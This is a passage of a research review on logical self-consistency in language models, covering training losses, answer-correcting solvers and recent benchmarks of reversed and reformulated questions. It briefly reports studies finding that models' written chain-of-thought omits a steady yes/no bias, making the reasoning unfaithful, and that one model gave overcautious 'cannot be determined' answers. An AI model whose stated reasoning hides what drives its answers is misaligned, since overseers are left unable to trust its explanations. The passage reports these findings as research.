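To judge where a model falls within this range, Johnson and Marasović compare it with random placement. If the $a$ right answers landed on the $2n$ questions at random, the probability of exactly $c$ fully right pairs would be

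$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ complete pairs, then the pairs with a single right answer, then which question in each of those pairs is answered right. The denominator counts all the ways to place $a$ right answers. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the model's own $c$. It is near 100% for a model that is more consistent than random placement would make it, and near 0% for one that is less consistent.

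A model can improve on both ordinary measures and still have a lower relative consistency. In one of Johnson and Marasović's examples with 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 fully right pairs has a relative consistency of 93.0%. Another with 150 right answers and 55 fully right pairs has 37.1%, because distributing its right answers at random would give about 56 fully right pairs. The second model is better to use, but its training did less to encourage consistency. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

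The same idea helps interpret Asai and Hajishirzi's violation rates. With two possible answers, a contradictory pair contains exactly one mistake, so if a share $\alpha$ of answers is right and the mistakes fall at random, about $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of the pairs will be contradictory. If accuracy on QuaRel's reversed questions equals accuracy on the originals, random placement would give 32% violations at RoBERTa's 80% accuracy and 25.5% at the full method's 85%. The actual rates were 19.2% and 10.3%, so violations fell by more than the gain in accuracy would explain.

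The formula never exceeds 50%, whatever the accuracy. Plain RoBERTa's 65.2% on HotpotQA is therefore too high to come from randomly placed mistakes. The model tended to give the same name to both questions. In Asai and Hajishirzi's example, it chose rhodotypos over corokia both when asked which plant was native to Asia and when asked which was *not* native to Asia.

### What RoBERTa got right on HotpotQA

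We can also work out how badly RoBERTa must have done on the reversed questions. Treat F1 as accuracy, and suppose that every answer is one of the two names in the question. RoBERTa contradicted itself on 65.2% of pairs, so it can have got both questions right on at most 34.8%. It can also have got a reversed question right after missing the original, but it missed only 24.5% of the originals. Its accuracy on the reversed questions was therefore at most

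$$34.8\% + 24.5\% = 59.3\%$$

This figure is the best case, which assumes RoBERTa never got both questions of a pair wrong. The true figure could be as low as 10.3%.

After training on the generated questions, the model got 78.0% of the original questions right and contradicted itself on 6.3% of pairs. Even if every contradiction came from a wrong answer to the reversed question, the model got 71.7% of the reversed questions right. So accuracy on reversed questions rose by at least 12 points, while the ordinary score rose by 2.5. Most of what the model learned doesn't appear in its F1 score because HotpotQA has few reversed questions.

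An earlier study, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), helps explain how RoBERTa could score 75.5 without comparing much. It tested a BERT model that read each HotpotQA paragraph separately and so could not compare two of them. The model scored 54.5 F1, close to chance, on comparison questions that needed both paragraphs. It scored 70.5 on the 17% of comparison questions that needed only one, such as which of two writers was from England.

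The bounds are rough because RoBERTa's accuracy on the questions the program reversed may not have been 75.5%. F1 gives partial credit, and the program can't reverse every question.

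## Other ways to get consistent answers, and where models stand now

Asai and Hajishirzi's training made contradictions rarer but didn't eliminate them. Other researchers have tried different training methods, and some leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. Comparing these approaches takes care because researchers use "self-consistency" to mean at least three different things.

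*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), uses "consistency" to mean agreement among answers to logically related questions, which is what the 2020 rules address. The word can also mean giving the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) used it in the name of a method, self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning for one question and returns the answer they reach most often.

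Majority voting handles each question separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between the answers to two questions. If a model answers "Mercury" nine times out of ten both when asked where the sun looks larger and when asked where it looks smaller, the vote returns "Mercury" for both questions.

### Matching whole answer distributions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, worked on agreement across paraphrases. In a conversation about Leonardo da Vinci, a user might ask "Was he close with anyone else?", which makes sense only after the earlier questions. Kim and colleagues used a second model to rewrite such questions so that they could stand alone. They then trained the question-answering model to treat the original question as it treated the rewritten one:

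$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = \text{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid q, H)\,\|\,P_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid \tilde{q}, \tilde{H})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the original question, $H$ is the conversation so far, and the tildes mark the rewritten versions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The second distribution comes from a frozen copy of the model, so this term changes only how the model answers the original question.

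Asai and Hajishirzi compared only the probability of the labelled answer to each question. If a model gives the right span a probability of 0.6 for both questions but spreads the other 0.4 over different wrong spans, their loss is zero and the KL loss is not. This makes no difference on a two-choice dataset like QuaRel, where the second probability is always one minus the first. The KL loss would also be awkward to apply to reversed questions with span answers, because someone would have to decide what each wrong span turns into when the question is reversed.

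RoBERTa's F1 rose from 66.5 to 67.7 on QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions, and from 65.8 to 68.1 on CANARD, a subset of QuAC that people had rewritten by hand. When Kim and colleagues added the rewritten questions to the training data without the loss, RoBERTa scored 65.9 on QuAC, below the baseline, and 66.2 on CANARD. Most of the gain therefore came from the loss, whereas on HotpotQA in 2020 all of it came from the extra questions. This may be because a rewritten question is easier than the original, so the model's answer to it is worth imitating.

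### One loss for any logical rule

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used a single loss that works for any rule in propositional logic. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. For each fact in a rule, they ask the model a yes-or-no question and take the probability of "yes". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations of true and false that the rule allows.

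One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Write $p_1$ for the probability that the model gives to "flower" and $p_2$ for "mortal". Only one combination breaks the rule, a daffodil that is a flower but not mortal, so the loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - p_1(1 - p_2)\big)$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, the forbidden combination has probability 0.36 and the loss is 0.45. Training can reduce the loss by raising $p_2$, the model's probability that daffodils are mortal, or by lowering $p_1$, its probability that they are flowers.

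An earlier paper on LoCo-LMs, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), acknowledges this problem and addresses it by adding known facts to the rules. If "a daffodil is a flower" has to be true, the rule allows only the case where both statements are true, and the loss becomes −log(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.62. That is the ordinary task loss for two labelled facts. The rule supplies the second label from the first, much as Asai and Hajishirzi's program worked out the answers to its new questions.

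The number of combinations doubles with every fact in a rule, so Calanzone and colleagues first compile each rule into a compact circuit, which took about 2.5 milliseconds per rule on one dataset. They worked with Llama 2 models. The 70-billion-parameter version answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not. They report that, when few facts were available for training, their loss made models more factual and more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning did.

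REPAIR, a method from *Aligning with Logic* (2024), changes the training data instead, which makes it closer to Asai and Hajishirzi's augmentation. The data are judgments about which of two items is better. These preferences should be transitive, they shouldn't depend on which item comes first, and they should reverse when the question is which item is worse. REPAIR refines and extends the data to fit these rules better, and models trained on the result were more consistent without agreeing less with human preferences. I think transitivity is a less secure rule for preferences than for the sizes of planets, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Data that hides these cycles makes people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

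### Correcting the answers afterwards

Macaw, a question-answering model, answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, corrects such contradictions without retraining the model. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, ConCoRD collects several candidate answers to each question, then uses an NLI model to find which candidates support or contradict each other. A solver picks the set of answers with the best total score, based on both the original model's confidence and the agreement between answers.

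Integer linear programming is a stricter way to do this. The solver chooses an answer $y_i$ to every question at once so as to maximize

$$\sum_i \log p_i(y_i)$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the model's probability for that answer, and it may only consider sets of answers that obey every rule. Violations are therefore zero by construction.

A solver can make answers consistent without making them right. On the question about protected ears, plain RoBERTa gave "more" a probability of 0.79 on the original question and 0.87 on the reversed one. If the rest went to "less", the correct pair of answers, "more" then "less", scores 0.79 × 0.13, or 0.10, while "less" then "more" scores 0.21 × 0.87, or 0.18. The solver picks the second pair, and the model goes from one right answer to none. After training on the generated questions, the probabilities of "more" were 0.93 and 0.72, and the same calculation gives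 two right answers. So it makes sense to combine a solver with better training.

Rajaby Faghihi, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DomiKnowS*, a software library for adding logical rules to neural networks, applied Asai and Hajishirzi's rules to WIQA in this way. Linear programming raised accuracy from 74.2% to 79.1%, and combining it with a training loss raised it to 80.4%. In a later benchmark, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023), in *GLUECons*, ran a similar comparison and also counted violations:

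| RoBERTa on WIQA (%) | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 74.8 | 8.6 |
| Primal-dual loss | 76.9 | 11.4 |
| Sampling loss | 77.3 | 4.4 |
| Linear programming | 78.8 | 0 |
| Sampling loss and linear programming | 78.9 | 0 |
| Primal-dual loss and linear programming | 78.4 | 0 |

The primal-dual loss adjusts the weight of each rule during training according to how badly the model breaks it. The sampling loss approximates the kind of loss that LoCo-LMs use. The primal-dual loss improved accuracy but made violations more common, even though it penalizes them directly.

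Linear programming added 4.0 points, compared with 1.0 point for Asai and Hajishirzi's method on the same test set, though their baseline was 2.7 points higher. Unlike a model that answers one question at a time, the solver needs the model's probabilities for all the related questions before it answers any, so it can use a confident answer to one to correct an unsure answer to another. This suits a test set with about a hundred questions per paragraph. But a person who asks only whether stormy weather causes more erosion gets the model's original answer, because the solver has nothing to compare it with. To improve on that answer, the system would have to write the related questions itself or store its earlier answers.

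The solver also depends on a decent model. RoBERTa trained on 30% of the WIQA training data had 60.5% accuracy, and linear programming added only 1.9 points. On another *GLUECons* task, recognizing handwritten digits when only the sums of pairs were known, linear programming made an untrained model slightly worse. Using the same rules during training raised accuracy from 9% to over 98%.

### Reversed questions for recent models

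Large language models that write out their reasoning still sometimes contradict themselves on reversed comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". In each pair, the right answer to one question is "yes" and to the other is "no". An automatic filter removed pairs where giving the same answer to both questions wouldn't be a contradiction.

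In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered "no" to the first, and the reason it gave was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second, and the reason it gave was that the two places are too far apart for the comparison to mean much. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times.

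Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair against a model only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all the questions of the same type, such as those about which book is shorter, the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least five percentage points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

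By this standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04%, or two pairs, when it could use 1,024 tokens of extended thinking. Its rate rose slightly with 64,000 tokens, because the extra thinking sometimes led it to give an answer where it had previously declined to. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which was about equally accurate.

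The conditions exclude contradictions from random mistakes, so these rates are lower than an ordinary violation rate would be. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, and a steady lean toward "no" that is missing from the reasoning is evidence that it doesn't. They acknowledge that changing the wording might instead change which facts a model recalls. As evidence against this explanation, they could partly predict the lean from a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

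### Five versions of the same question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, such as a double negation or a contrapositive (replacing "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining"). A model is consistent on a family only if it gets all five questions right.

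| Results from April 2026 (%) | Base question right | Base question and its negation right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 94.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 92.3 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 98.6 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.1 | 96.9 |

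If GPT-5.4-mini had been 98.9% accurate on every version and its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because some versions were much harder for it. In families with a contrapositive, it got both the base question and the contrapositive right only 72.4% of the time. In families with a passive-voice rewording, it got both the base question and the rewording right 98.7% of the time.

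The middle column, where an added "not" reverses the answer, is the closest to what Asai and Hajishirzi trained for. All of these models handle it well. Before the extra training, RoBERTa contradicted itself on 65.2% of such pairs in HotpotQA. The tasks are different, but a single "not" is clearly no longer the obstacle it was in 2020.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. Gu and Chen found that the model had answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. This looks more like excessive caution than self-contradiction. Their questions also come from templates, and developers have released stronger models since April.

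### Larger models can score worse on transitivity

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They measured the probability a model assigned to certain next words, such as "dog" or "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a", rather than asking it questions. They then converted these into probabilities that each statement is true.

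If a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a Golden Retriever is a mammal. Only one of the eight ways to make these three statements true or false breaks this rule, so a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would satisfy it with a probability of 7/8. Richardson and colleagues counted an example as consistent if the model satisfied the rule with a probability above 7/8.

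The share of consistent examples fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 81.0% for the model with 270 million parameters, 69.0% with 1 billion, 46.9% with 4 billion and 40.4% with 12 billion. It fell from 52.7% to 35.2% in Llama 3 models and from 76.4% to 56.4% in Qwen3 models.

Richardson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean larger models reason worse, and a simple calculation shows why. If a small model gives each premise a probability of only 0.3, its chance of breaking the rule is at most 0.09, below the 1/8 limit, whatever probability it gives the conclusion. A larger model that gives each premise 0.9 has to give the conclusion at least 0.85 to pass. It can fail simply because "dog" is a more natural next word than "mammal", and larger models did tend to favor the specific word over the general one.

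### Why the scores can't be compared

Two imaginary models illustrate how each of these tests measures something different. One is certain of the wrong answer to every question, but reverses its answer whenever the question is reversed. The other answers every question by flipping a coin.

| Measure | Always wrong | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry violation rate, as in 2020 (lower is better) | 0% | 50% |
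| Arcuschin and colleagues' rate (lower is better) | 0% | about 0% |
| Gu and Chen's family consistency (higher is better) | 0% | about 3% |
| Richardson and colleagues' transitivity score (higher is better) | 100% | 0% |

The coin-flipping model contradicts itself on half of all pairs, but it scores almost perfectly on Arcuschin and colleagues' measure because it does not consistently favor "yes" or "no". The model that is always wrong gets the best possible score on three of the measures and the worst on Gu and Chen's, the only one that requires correct answers. The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini therefore cannot be used to judge which model is more consistent, and neither figure is comparable to the 5.8% that Asai and Hajishirzi reported on WIQA.

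### How later papers describe the 2020 method

Later authors have used Asai and Hajishirzi's rules more than their loss. *DomiKnowS* and *GLUECons* adopted the symmetry and transitivity rules for WIQA but enforced them with other methods, and Kim and colleagues mention the loss mainly to explain how their own differs.

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues list the paper as a remedy for failures of transitivity. They mistakenly write that it uses the rules "to prompt the models to generate complemental statements". In the 2020 method, a rule-based program writes the extra questions without a language model. They correctly describe the extra training data and the consistency loss.

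Cheng and colleagues also object that the method covers only negation and transitivity, and that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. The first objection is fair: the method leaves out contraposition, for example, on which GPT-5.4-mini did so badly. The WIQA results are mildly encouraging on the second, since adding mostly symmetric questions also made transitivity violations rarer.
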